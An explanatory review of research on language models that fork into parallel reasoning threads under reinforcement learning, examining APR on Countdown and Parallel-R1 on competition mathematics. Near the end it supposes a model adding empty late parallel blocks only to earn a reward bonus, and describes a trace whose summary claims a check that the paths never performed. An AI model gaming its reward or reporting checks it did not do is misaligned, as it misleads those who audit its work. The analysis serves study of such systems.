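# Division of labor among parallel reasoning threads trained by reinforcement learning

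## Parallel threads and what would count as dividing the work

In parallel reasoning, a language model works on one problem in several threads at once and then combines the results. A *thread* is one continuous run of text generation. Since 2025, several research groups have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach models when to open threads and how to use their results. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares the aim to a software project in which separate teams build the database, the user interface and the networking layer. Training does not guarantee this division of work, since threads can also make competing attempts at the whole problem or repeat the same work.

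### Why one long trace is slow

A language model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and draws one. Yang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Multiverse*, write the probability of a text of L tokens as a product of such steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

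In the formula, token 500 depends on tokens 1 to 499, so extra hardware cannot start it early. This makes reasoning models slow, because they write out a long working, or *trace*, before they answer. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a serial model of 8 billion parameters as a baseline. Its traces averaged 15,100 tokens over six mathematics benchmarks, and 24,600 on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American school competition. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that traces on difficult problems can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or even millions.

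Longer reasoning also takes up more of the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account. Every dead end stays in the window, and because each new token attends to all earlier ones, the computation needed for generation grows with the square of the length. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limit with Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to reach a target. In the paper's example, a single thread fills its window before it reaches a solution.

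### Voting over whole traces, and forking inside one

The older way to use parallel hardware is to run the model many times on the same question and take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) named this method self-consistency. Its experiments sampled up to 40 independent traces per question, and accuracy rose with the number of traces. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that different correct routes lead to the same answer, while errors tend to lead to different ones. If 22 of 40 traces end in "12", nine in "8" and the rest in various other numbers, the method returns 12.

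Voting can make an answer more reliable, but it does not make it arrive sooner. Speed depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of tokens that the model must produce one after another, and under voting that chain is still an entire trace. Lian et al. and Pan et al. also object that traces sampled without coordination repeat much of the same reasoning.

A model can instead branch partway through a trace, so that the branches share a beginning. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) tests this change alone. The method generates one trace, picks points inside it, samples continuations from those points and takes a majority vote as before. Accuracy was comparable to sampling from the start, with 7–30% fewer tokens and 38–57% less running time. The method does not assign different jobs to the branches, so a saving in tokens or time is not evidence that threads have divided a problem.

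### One fork and one join

In the systems relevant here, the model itself controls when to branch and, later, when to merge. Suppose the question is how many pairs of integers (x, y) satisfy x² + y² = 25. The *parent thread* writes a few lines and splits the problem into the cases x = 0, positive x and negative x. It then *forks*, or starts new threads, one for each case. Each new thread receives a *fork message*, a short description of its task, such as "count the solutions with x positive".

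Designs differ in what else a new thread has in its context. In the system of Lian and colleagues, the parent writes the fork messages as a numbered outline, and software outside the model sends one request per entry. Each request contains the question, everything the parent has written so far, the full outline and the thread's number. Each thread therefore has the other threads' assignments in its context, but none of their working. Pan and colleagues give each thread only its own message.

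The threads then run side by side until each one ends, and the parent takes back their results in a step called the *join*. Lian and colleagues paste the full text of every thread into the parent's context. In the system of Pan and colleagues, each thread writes its own return message. On Countdown, this message includes a solution path if the thread found one, and no path if its search failed. Either way, the parent resumes writing, and in the example it adds 2 + 5 + 5 to get 12.

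Copying each thread's full reasoning back to the parent preserves it but fills the parent's context window. Short returns save space but give the parent less to check. Liu and colleagues show that even short returns add up, using a task with T rounds and N workers in which each worker needs messages of M tokens from k others. A serial trace needs a context that grows as TNkM, because it holds all the reasoning. Forks and joins reduce this to TNM, where the factor N remains because every message still passes through the parent.

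An invented example shows the effect on speed. The parent writes 100 tokens before the fork and 50 after the join, and the threads write 80, 300 and 320 tokens, for a total of 850. The critical path is 100 + 320 + 50 = 470 tokens because the parent has to wait for the slowest thread, a drawback of parallel reasoning that *Second Thought* (2026) also points out. If each thread instead ignores its message and counts all the solutions, using 700 tokens, the total rises to 2,250 and the critical path rises to 850, the same length as a trace with no fork.

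Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* that a model fresh from pretraining cannot generate valid forked traces for reinforcement learning to work on, because it has not been trained on the markers that open and close a thread. Researchers therefore begin with a *cold start*, supervised training on example traces that already contain forks. Lian and colleagues used 959 examples, made by having GPT-5 rewrite serial traces. Pan and colleagues trained on 500,000 traces from a conventional search program. These examples already divide the work, so a tidy split in the finished model may be an imitation of GPT-5 or of the search program. Attributing the split to the reward requires comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning.

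### One score for the whole trace

The reward in most of this work is an *outcome reward*: 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. The usual training method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets out. For each question the model produces a group of complete answers, or rollouts. A checker scores every one. The method then computes an *advantage* for each rollout i, which measures how far its reward r_i lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

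$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)+\varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Finally, the method updates the model to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Four rollouts on the equation above might give the answers 12, 10, 8 and 4. Their rewards would then be 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollout would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

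Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the output. Under such rewards, the signal can distinguish good rollouts from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within a rollout. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes a trace that is correct except for one slip, where training penalizes the sound steps as heavily as the faulty ones. Similarly, padding in a successful trace is rewarded as much as the useful steps, so *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) proposes redistributing the signal toward steps that later reasoning uses.

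When a trace contains threads, the rollout is the whole tree, and the parent and every thread get the same number. Suppose the thread with the message "x negative" in the rollout that answered 12 counted the positive solutions again, but the parent noticed the symmetry and got the total right. That thread receives +1.73, like the two that followed their instructions. Suppose also that all three threads in the rollout that answered 10 counted correctly, but the parent forgot to add the two solutions with x = 0. The three threads receive −0.58 because of the parent's mistake.

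Lian and colleagues show that sharing one advantage across all segments is the correct estimator for a reward on the whole trace. The log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its segments, so the gradient of the expected reward is a sum of terms, one per segment, each multiplied by the same advantage. They also add a bonus for shortening the critical path, but this bonus is part of the single score that all threads share.

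A correct estimator can still be a poor guide to which thread helped. Over many rollouts, habits that raise the chance of a right answer appear more often in above-average traces, so training strengthens them. It also strengthens whatever regularly accompanies them, including a thread that contributes nothing. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues informally, without a proof or a rate, that the signal for any single decision becomes harder to tell from noise as more decisions share one reward. Zhang also observes that researchers cannot determine what a fork contributed from recorded traces alone unless some runs forked at a given point and others, from the same point, did not.

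### Four possible results, on one equation

The reward does not specify a division of labor, so training could leave the threads in any of four arrangements. Finding the twelve integer solutions of x² + y² = 25 is a small enough problem to illustrate all four.

The threads may *split the problem into parts*, with each thread doing a different part, so that the answer depends on all of them. The division into x = 0, positive x and negative x is an example. Without the thread for negative x, the count comes out as 7. Zhang and colleagues call such threads AND-branches, and Yang and colleagues call them collective.

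The threads may instead *split into alternatives*, making different attempts or searching different regions, where one success is enough. One thread might list the values of x in turn. Another might use the theorem that uses an integer's divisors to count the ways to write it as a sum of two squares. A third might draw a circle of radius 5 and find the integer points on it. All three methods give 12, and the parent needs only one of them. Zhang and colleagues call these OR-branches, and Yang and colleagues call them selective branches.

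The distinction depends on the question as well as on the threads. If the task were to find a single solution, the same division by the sign of x would be a split into alternatives, because once one thread found (3, 4), no other thread would need to finish.

In *redundant sampling*, the threads make essentially the same attempt. All three list x from −5 to 5 and differ almost only in wording. Qian and colleagues report many near-duplicate threads in a model trained with outcome rewards.

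The remaining possibility is an *opaque partition*, in which the threads differ consistently and each one matters, but no short description predicts what each will do. For example, the first thread might return (5, 0), (−3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, −3), while the other two return four different solutions each, for all twelve in total. When the run is repeated, each thread returns the same share, and on a new equation the three again divide the solutions without overlap, but the division can't be described more simply than by listing each thread's solutions. An outcome reward would be the same for this arrangement as for the tidy one, since both yield all twelve solutions.

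The labels in a trace are not enough to determine whether a model has divided a problem into parts or tried alternative approaches to it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model must make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. It opens three threads marked as subtasks: one tries to multiply 6 by a 4 made from the other numbers, one starts from 9 × 10 and divides, and one checks for simpler alternatives. The second finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The paper defines a subtask as something the answer requires, but this answer needed neither the first thread nor the third, so the threads were alternative approaches despite their label.

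Counts of the two kinds of split also disagree. Yang and colleagues looked for stretches of serial traces that could have run in parallel, and classed about 79% of these branches as collective. Zhang and colleagues did a similar exercise and classed most of the parallelizable steps as alternatives. Both studies include traces from DeepSeek-R1, for which Zhang and colleagues classed 68.5% of these steps as alternatives on one set of mathematics problems and 73.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The problem sets differ, and one study counts branches while the other counts steps, which may explain part of the gap. Some of it probably also comes from where the annotators drew the line between the two kinds. Both figures describe work that a serial model could have shared out, so they are weak evidence of what trained threads do.

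### Simultaneous, different, describable

Discussions of parallel reasoning often mix up three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the threads ran at the same time, which timings and the length of the critical path show. The second is whether they did different work, which requires comparing their contents and preferably testing what happens to the answer when one thread is missing. The third is whether a person can say what each thread did, and the test is whether a short description, fixed in advance, predicts a thread's behavior on new problems.

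A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. Forty traces sampled for a vote may run simultaneously but all do the same work. The model of Lian and colleagues can write its threads one after another as ordinary serial text, and threads that divide a problem still divide it when they run in sequence. An opaque partition passes the first two tests but fails the third. A fork message records an assignment, but the thread may not carry it out. Threads may also fail to follow researchers' instructions. *Parallel-R1* (2025) uses a prompt that calls for "at least two distinct and independent reasoning paths", but whether the paths are distinct remains to be measured.

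Redundant threads multiply the number of tokens and may not reduce the waiting time, as in the example with invented lengths above. Repeated attempts can still outvote a random error, but each additional attempt helps less. *OPE* (2026) identifies the saturation of shared information among parallel paths as a basic limit on parallel thinking.

This also matters to anyone who checks a model's work by reading its subtasks. Zhang's survey treats the record of forks, messages and returns as a common unit for auditing such systems, and three fork messages are quicker to read than three long traces. But reading the messages alone is safe only if the threads do what those messages describe. A checker who mistakes redundant threads for independent ones will count their agreement as confirmation, when it may be the same error repeated. If the partition is opaque, the messages would not show which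 thread covered which cases, so a reader who found a solution missing could not tell from them where to look.

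## Adaptive Parallel Reasoning: training added threads, not better-chosen ones

Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR), which Pan and colleagues released in April 2025, is an early example of a model that learned to split its reasoning into parallel threads. The model is very small, with 228 million parameters excluding token embeddings, and was trained only on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy by about eight points. According to a control experiment in the same paper, nearly all of that gain came from opening more threads, and there was little sign that the model learned to divide the search among them better.

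### Countdown and the serial baseline

In Countdown, a player must make a target number from four given numbers, using each exactly once, and may add, subtract, multiply and divide. Pan and colleagues give the example of 22, 26, 31 and 53 with the target 27. One solution is 22 + 31 = 53, then 53 ÷ 53 = 1, then 26 + 1 = 27.

Each step replaces two numbers with one. The remaining numbers and the target make up a *state*. For example, the step 22 + 31 = 53 leaves the numbers {26, 53, 53}. Six pairs and four operations give up to 24 first steps, followed by up to 12 second steps and 4 third steps, for a total of up to 1,152 complete sequences. The puzzle doesn't show which first step is right, so the player has to search.

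Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, taught a language model to write such a search out as text. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of the format, with all the dead ends included, for the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The trace begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is left over, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. After backtracking, the search fails again with 2 × 3 = 6, then reaches the target with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

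Gandhi and colleagues produced 500,000 of these traces with twelve hand-written search strategies. Only about 57% of the traces reached the target, yet a model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the same model trained only on clean solutions. However, a trace with five starting numbers can run to 60,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 that fit in the model's context window.

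Pan and colleagues kept that window size and built a stronger serial baseline, SoS+. Its example traces mix depth-first search, which follows one line of steps to the end before backing up, with breadth-first search, which checks the options at each level. SoS+ solved 57.3% of problems, compared with 49.5% for a model trained on the original kind of trace.

### What each thread receives and returns

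APR adds two operations, `spawn` and `join`, to the written search. `spawn` takes a list of text strings and starts one child thread for each, with that string as its only context. `join` ends the child and sends back its solution path, if it found one.

Suppose the parent forks at the start of the example with target 27. It might send one child the step 22 + 31 = 53, which leaves 26, 53 and 53, and another child the step 53 − 26 = 27, which leaves 22, 27 and 31. The first child can reach the target by dividing 53 by 53 and adding the result to 26. The second already has a 27, but it must also use 22 and 31, and the three numbers cannot be combined to make 27. The parent receives the first child's path and copies it out as the answer.

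The threads search alternatives, and only one needs to succeed. Failed searches also don't take up space in the parent's context window, which is a large part of APR's advantage. On a server with eight GPUs, APR solved about 75% of problems at roughly five seconds each, compared with 57% for SoS+ at the same latency.

The model learned this procedure from 500,000 example traces generated by a symbolic solver, a search program that forks in the same way. Pan and colleagues trained the model from scratch on these traces for about ten passes. They also included the number of child threads in the model's input during training so that they could later request a particular number, which the control experiment depends on.

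### The gain disappears at ten threads

Reinforcement learning followed, using GRPO with a reward for a correct solution. The run lasted only 150 steps, each with 64 problems and five rollouts per problem. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.4%. The average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2 and average sequence length from 1,471 to 1,796 tokens, while total token use increased by 52.5%.

Pan and colleagues conclude that broad search works better on Countdown than deep search, and that reinforcement learning moved the model toward it. The reward depends on correctness, with no penalty for using more threads or tokens. This encourages adding threads, since an extra one may find a solution that the others missed. Each thread has its own context window, so an extra thread takes little away from the others.

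But the model might also have learned to choose better steps, or to give its threads more useful starting points. To separate the two explanations, Pan and colleagues asked the model for ten threads, the maximum, both before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 83.2% before and 83.3% after. So when asked for ten threads, the model was already as accurate before reinforcement learning as it was afterward when it chose the number itself.

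The paper repeats the comparison at several *temperatures*. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

| Accuracy of APR | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.1 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses thread count, before RL | 75.5% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 67.8% |
| Model chooses thread count, after RL | 83.4% | 82.9% | 81.3% | 76.4% |
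| Ten threads requested, before RL | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| Ten threads requested, after RL | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 81.9% |

Only the last column shows a gain at a fixed thread count, of 1.8 points, compared with 8.6 points when the model chose the number of threads. The 1.8-point gain could reflect better decisions, or training could have made the model's choices less random, so that sampling at temperature 1.0 does less damage. The serial baseline, SoS+, points to the second explanation, because reinforcement learning raised its score by 10 points at temperature 1.0 but by only 2.7 at temperature 0, from 57.3% to 60.0%.

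SoS+ gained 2.7 points and APR gained 7.9, which also fits the idea that most of the improvement came from extra search. SoS+ has to fit everything into one context window, and its token use grew by only 20.9%. However, Pan and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times higher for SoS+ to keep training stable, which may explain some of the difference in gains.

The control is convincing about the eight points, but it leaves open whether the trained model also learned which puzzles need fewer threads. It may have, since it reached 83.4% with an average of 8.2 threads, about the same accuracy as with ten. But at temperature 1.0 it did 5.5 points worse when it chose the number of threads itself than when it used ten, which is evidence against this. A fairer check would hold the earlier model to the same average number of threads. This kind of equal-compute comparison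 is useful for other systems too.

The other gap is that Pan and colleagues report the before-and-after comparison only at ten threads, where the parent's choices matter least. Ten threads can cover most of the promising first steps, whatever the parent prefers. With three threads, leaving out the right first step would hurt performance much more, and an improvement in the parent's choices would be easier to detect.

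### Where the different starting points came from

APR's threads started in different places, but so did the threads in the solver's traces. At a fork, the solver lists the possible next steps, ranks them by a rule of thumb, keeps the best few and gives each resulting state to a separate child. A model that copies these traces well will send its children to different states before it receives any reward.

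The rule of thumb adds up the numbers in a state and measures how far the total lies from the nearest factor of the target:

$$h=\min_j\left|f_j-\sum_i n_i\right|$$

Here the n_i are the numbers left and the f_j are the factors of the target. For the target 27, the factors are 1, 3, 9 and 27. The step 53 − 31 = 22 leaves 22, 22 and 26, which add up to 70, a distance of 43. This is the smallest distance among first steps with whole-number results, and the step leads to a solution through 22 ÷ 22 = 1 and 26 + 1 = 27. The step 22 + 31 = 53 leaves a total of 132, a distance of 105, which ranks it behind all six subtractions.

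The solver chose where to fork much more crudely. Pan and colleagues found it hard to write a good test for a promising state, so they had the solver treat a random 10% of states as promising and relied on reinforcement learning to improve the choice. Random selection clearly left room for improvement, so accuracy at ten threads should have risen if the model had learned to choose much better. At temperature 0, it changed by a tenth of a point.

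Sending threads to different parts of the search may still have helped a lot, but the evidence for this comes from before reinforcement learning. With ten threads and temperature 1.0, the supervised model solved 80.1% of problems. Pan and colleagues compared it with eight separate searches per problem by the serial model, SoS+, at about 24,000 tokens. These solved only 68.4%, even though a problem counted as solved if any one of the eight succeeded. A single SoS+ search at this temperature succeeds 48.1% of the time, so eight would solve more than 99% if all problems were equally hard and the searches were independent. They solved fewer because they kept failing on the same problems.

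Part of APR's 11.7-point lead comes from having room for a wider search, not from coordination among threads. The traces for SoS+, the serial solver, kept at most five next steps at each state, while those for APR kept up to fifteen. In the example with target 27, the step 22 + 31 = 53 appears only in the longer list. Eight searches with the same short list can all miss the same solution. When Pan and colleagues gave SoS+ the longer list as well, its accuracy fell to 50.9% because the traces no longer fitted into the context window.

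*Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026), a survey whose second author also worked on APR, credits Pan and colleagues with introducing this approach to reasoning. Xie and Lian write that such models can learn to produce "unique, non-overlapping subtasks", and that reinforcement learning teaches general ways to decompose a problem without domain-specific rules. These claims may hold for later systems, but in APR itself the solver supplied the separate starting points and ranked them by a rule made for Countdown. Having separate starting points also doesn't establish whether the threads' subtasks overlapped.

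### Different first steps can lead to the same state

Suppose the parent in the example gives one child 53 − 26 = 27 and another 31 − 22 = 9. The first child has 22, 27 and 31 left and might next try 31 − 22 = 9. The second has 9, 26 and 53 left and might next try 53 − 26 = 27. If both do, each is left with 9 and 27, which can make 36, 18, 243 or 3, but not 27. Both children then write out the same dead ends, and neither can detect the duplication because no thread can read another's text before the join.

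Successful searches can coincide too. The first steps 22 + 31 = 53, 53 − 31 = 22 and 53 − 22 = 31 each produce a pair of equal numbers, and dividing one by the other leaves 1 and 26. Three children with these three assignments could all return a solution, and the parent would learn nothing from the second and third. (A later version of Countdown asks for several different solutions, which makes such coincidences more costly.)

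Swaps of this kind are common. Any first step leaves three numbers: its result and the two numbers it did not use. A third of the possible second steps combine those two unused numbers, and taking the same two steps in reverse order always leads to the same state. So a complete search repeats a good deal of work even if each first step goes to exactly one thread.

Gandhi and colleagues print a full trace that shows the effect on a small scale. The numbers are 24, 36, 44 and 74, and the target is 18. The trace tries five first steps and five second steps after each, which gives 25 states with two numbers left. Only 18 of these are distinct, and each of the seven repeats comes from a different first step than the state it duplicates. Two repeats come from taking the same two steps in the opposite order, such as 74 − 24 and 44 − 36. The other five come from regrouping. For example, 74 − 44 =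 30 followed by 36 − 30 = 6 leaves 6 and 24, and so does 74 − 36 = 38 followed by 44 − 38 = 6. Five threads with one first step each would therefore have repeated seven of the 25 states.

Because a Countdown trace lists every state in a fixed format, a short program could count the overlap between APR's threads exactly. Gandhi and colleagues already supply a measure, which they used to compare search strategies. It divides the number of states that two traces share by the number of states in the longer trace:

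$$\text{alignment}(T_1,T_2)=\frac{|T_1\cap T_2|}{\max(|T_1|,|T_2|)}$$

Among the five groups of two-number states in the printed trace, seven of the ten pairs share one state and score 0.2, while the other three score 0, for an average of 0.14. The same calculation on APR's threads before and after reinforcement learning would show directly whether training had reduced the overlap between them. Pan and colleagues do not report it, and no one else appears to have published one like it.

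Gandhi and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for serial search. After further training for correctness, their models visited more of the states that one of the solver's rules of thumb favors. Reinforcement learning can thus change where a Countdown model searches, and APR's threads could have moved to different regions even though accuracy at ten threads stayed nearly constant.

Conventional parallel search programs are designed to handle repeated states. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014) describes a method that groups states into blocks and lets threads work at the same time only on blocks whose possible duplicates lie in separate places. Each thread can then check for repeats without waiting for the others. APR has no such check, so the parent can reduce overlap only through the starting points it assigns.

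### How far the result carries

Countdown is an unusually favorable task for adding threads. Its answer never depends on the results of more than one thread, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to split a problem into parts. The result may not generalize even to other search puzzles. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared a single backtracking search with several solutions sampled in parallel. Parallel sampling did better on Countdown, but the single search did better on Sudoku.

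The model's training also limits the conclusion. APR's model had no language pretraining and was trained on 500,000 examples of one way to divide a search before reinforcement learning, so it had few alternatives to try. A pretrained language model might have learned several ways to break up a problem, which would give reinforcement learning more to select from. Pan and colleagues list using pretrained models and training without the solver's examples as next steps.

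Lian and colleagues, an overlapping team, later applied the same fork and join to a pretrained model and competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues then gave separate rewards for splitting a problem into parts and for trying alternatives, and the bonus for alternatives gave the clearest gains in accuracy. Their best setting averaged 84.7% on their mathematics benchmarks, against 81.0% for the system of Lian and colleagues. *Parallel-R1* objects that earlier studies had shown reinforcement learning for parallel thinking "only on toy tasks such as Countdown", and applies it to general mathematics, where no solver can list the possible first steps and give one to each thread.

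## Parallel-R1: a model that forks less and later as it improves

Rewarding correct answers made the model open more threads in APR but fewer in *Parallel-R1*, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues released in September 2025. Their model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, forked in 95.6% of its answers after its cold start. After reinforcement learning that ended with a reward for accuracy alone, it forked in 27.3% or 13.6%, depending on the variant. The remaining forks came later in the solution. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a change of purpose, from exploring a problem to checking an answer, but the two traces they print give little support for that interpretation.

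### Tags learned on easy problems

The model writes serially until it produces a Parallel tag. It then writes two or more threads, each inside a pair of Path tags, and closes the block. The parent thread then compares their results in a Summary and continues with the whole block in its context. A solution may contain several blocks.

Unlike APR's threads, these receive no fork message. The parent may list two strategies before it opens a block, but the format does not assign either one to a thread.

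For the cold start, Zheng and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to write solutions in this format. It produced valid ones for 83.7% of 7,472 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for none of 17,916 problems from DAPO, a much harder set. They therefore taught the format on GSM8K and used reinforcement learning for the hard mathematics. For one variant, they filtered the examples with a program that checks whether every opening tag has a closing tag but does not compare the contents of the paths.

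The prompt called for a block wherever a step "may benefit from multiple perspectives or independent reasoning". That wording fits taking several views of one step better than dividing a problem into parts, so any tendency in the finished model to produce alternatives may come from the prompt.

### Whether one path can read another

Zheng and colleagues trained two variants. In Seen, nothing separates the paths, so a second path can read the first. It could try a different method, take the remaining cases, check the first path's result, or just copy the first path. The prompt forbids cross-references between paths, but nothing enforces this. Any such coordination takes time, because a path that uses another path's text has to wait for it.

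In the variant called Unseen, a mask restricts each token in a path to that path and the shared text before the block. Each path also gets its own range of position numbers, which encode where a token stands in the text. These paths can run simultaneously, but neither can react to the other. *OPE* writes parallel paths of this kind as N draws from one distribution, given the question Q:

$$P_i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid Q),\qquad i=1,\dots,N$$

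If the model would solve a problem by factoring 90% of the time and by another method 10% of the time, two independent draws use the same method with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A Seen path could read the first path's choice and take the other method every time.

Paths that can't see each other could still divide the work if they learned a convention based on position numbers, such as that the path with the lower numbers factors and the other does not. Reinforcement learning might find such a convention, though nobody has shown that it did. Xie and Lian say the threads in this family of systems all start from the same position number. If so, the paths couldn't use position numbers to tell themselves apart.

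Seen averaged 48.9% over four mathematics benchmarks, against 47.1% for Unseen with an accuracy-only reward and 45.1% for a serial model trained with GRPO on the same hard problems. (The "8.4%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, and equals 3.8 points in absolute terms.) But Seen also had an extra training stage, 35 steps of reinforcement learning on GSM8K in which an answer earned +1 if it was right and contained a block, and −1 otherwise. Without that stage, Seen averaged 46.6%, slightly below Unseen, so the ability to read the other path brought no visible gain when both models had the same training stages.

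Adding the GSM8K stage to Unseen lowered its average to 38.5%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that attention patterns learned under the mask on easy problems do not carry over to hard ones.

The serial model is also an imperfect control for the benefit of forking, because it did not begin with supervised training on solutions from the DeepSeek-derived teacher. Zheng and colleagues trained a second serial model on GSM8K and then on DAPO, and it averaged 45.3%, so the extra practice on easy problems does not explain the gain. But that model also lacked the supervised training. A third serial model, trained first on the same teacher's ordinary solutions, would show how much of the 3.8-point gain came from the blocks.

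### Paying for blocks

Zheng and colleagues tested how the reward affects forking on the Unseen variant. One run rewarded accuracy alone. Another used a tiered reward of +1.2 for a right answer with at least one block, +1.0 for a right answer without one, and −1.0 for anything else. A third alternated between the two, using the accuracy reward for eight of every ten steps and the tiered reward for the other two. The table also shows the serial GRPO model. The average for the tiered reward is calculated here from its four scores.

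| Training | Parallel ratio | AIME25 | AIME24 | AMC23 | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial GRPO | 0% | 14.8% | 18.5% | 63.6% | 83.5% | 45.1% |
| Unseen, accuracy only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 47.1% |
| Unseen, tiered reward | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% | 43.5% |
| Unseen, alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 46.8% |

The model that forked most scored worst, below even the serial model. Alternating the rewards raised the parallel ratio by almost 50 points but barely changed the average score, with gains on two benchmarks and losses on the other two. Xie and Lian likewise conclude that the alternating schedule did little for accuracy. The differences on individual benchmarks may not be reliable, because each AIME set has only 30 problems and the results don't include the spread across repeated training runs.

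A bonus of 0.2 on a fifth of the steps can change the parallel ratio this much because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group of rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts on an easy problem are right and four of them contain a block. Under the accuracy reward, every advantage is zero. Under the tiered reward, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so rollouts with a block get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. When a group also contains wrong answers, the gap between right and wrong accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the bonus has little effect on the advantages. The incentive to fork is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves every time, where a second path is least useful.

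The bonus also doesn't depend on what the block contains, so two copies of the same path earn as much as two different methods. Qian and colleagues used the same kind of schedule with an added reward for different openings, and their ratio fell from near 100% to about 65%, close to the 63.0% here.

When rewarded for accuracy alone, the model mostly stopped forking. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) reports that earlier parallel systems also often fall back to serial generation. Parallel-R1 differs from APR plausibly because its parent takes back all the text from each thread, and a second thread has little benefit when one line of reasoning can solve the problem. In APR, an extra thread added almost nothing to the parent's context.

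The low parallel ratio also makes it hard to attribute the higher scores to forking. Unseen with the accuracy reward beat the serial model by 2.0 points while forking in 13.6% of its answers. If the whole gain came from those answers, forking would have to raise their accuracy by almost 15 points. The same calculation for the alternating reward gives less than 3 points. The accuracy-only model may have learned to fork only where it helps most, or its serial reasoning may have improved too. Running the trained model with the Parallel tag blocked would distinguish these explanations.

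### A late block need not be a check

To track when the model forks, Zheng and colleagues divided the position of each parallel block's first token by the length of the whole solution. The average rose steadily during reinforcement learning, which means the model forked later in its solutions. They conclude that the model first uses parallel paths for "computational exploration" and later for "multi-perspective verification". They argue that a weak model needs to explore, but a stronger one could lose a right answer by exploring, so it is safer for it to solve the problem serially before opening a block.

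The Parallel-R1 paper includes one early and one late trace, both on the same AIME problem. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97, with both numbers written in base b. This means b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must also divide 56. As b + 7 is more than 16, it can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70.

In the early trace, the two paths are alternatives, each trying a different method. One finds the −56, lists factors and arrives at 21 and 49. The other sets 9b + 7 equal to (b + 7)(8 + k), expands the product wrongly and finds no solution. (Correct algebra gives b = (49 + 7k)/(1 − k), which is 49 for k = 0 and 21 for k = −1.) Only the first path reaches the right answer, although the caption describes both as converging on it. After the block, the parent derives the bases again and substitutes them, confirming that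 196 ÷ 28 = 7 and 448 ÷ 56 = 8.

The late trace reaches 70 before its block opens. One path then gives b > 7 as the requirement for the digits 9 and 7, which the condition b > 9 already guarantees. (The digit 9 actually requires b > 9.) The other path proposes solving 9b + 7 = k(b + 7) for whole numbers k, but drops the idea because computing the remainder "as above" is simpler. Solving the equation would have been a real check, since it gives b = 7(k − 1)/(9 − k), which is a whole number above 9 only for k = 7 (b = 21) and k = 8 (b = 49). Neither path tests 21 or 49, yet according to the summary the block "ultimately confirmed" them. Only the early trace tests its answer by substitution, and it does so outside the block.

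Two traces cannot show how often late blocks check anything. The rising average covers far more solutions, but it has other possible causes. Training may have removed more early blocks than late ones. In a hypothetical example, 60 blocks start a fifth of the way through their solutions and 40 start four fifths of the way through, so the average position is 0.44. If training removes 50 of the early blocks and 10 of the late ones, the average rises to 0.65 although no block has moved. The average also rises if the text after the block's opening gets shorter. A block that starts after 300 tokens has a position of 0.3 in a solution of 1,000 tokens and 0.5 in one of 600.

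The model could also be adding late blocks just to earn a bonus. When the reward includes one for using a block, the model can solve the problem serially and then add two harmless paths, as in the late trace. Blocks would then shift later in the same way, even if they checked nothing.

Even a path that recomputes the answer may add little. If the parent misreads 97 in base b as 9b + 9 and a path starts from the same expression, the path will confirm the error. A check is more than redundant sampling only if it can fail when the original derivation is wrong, such as one that substitutes the answer into the question.

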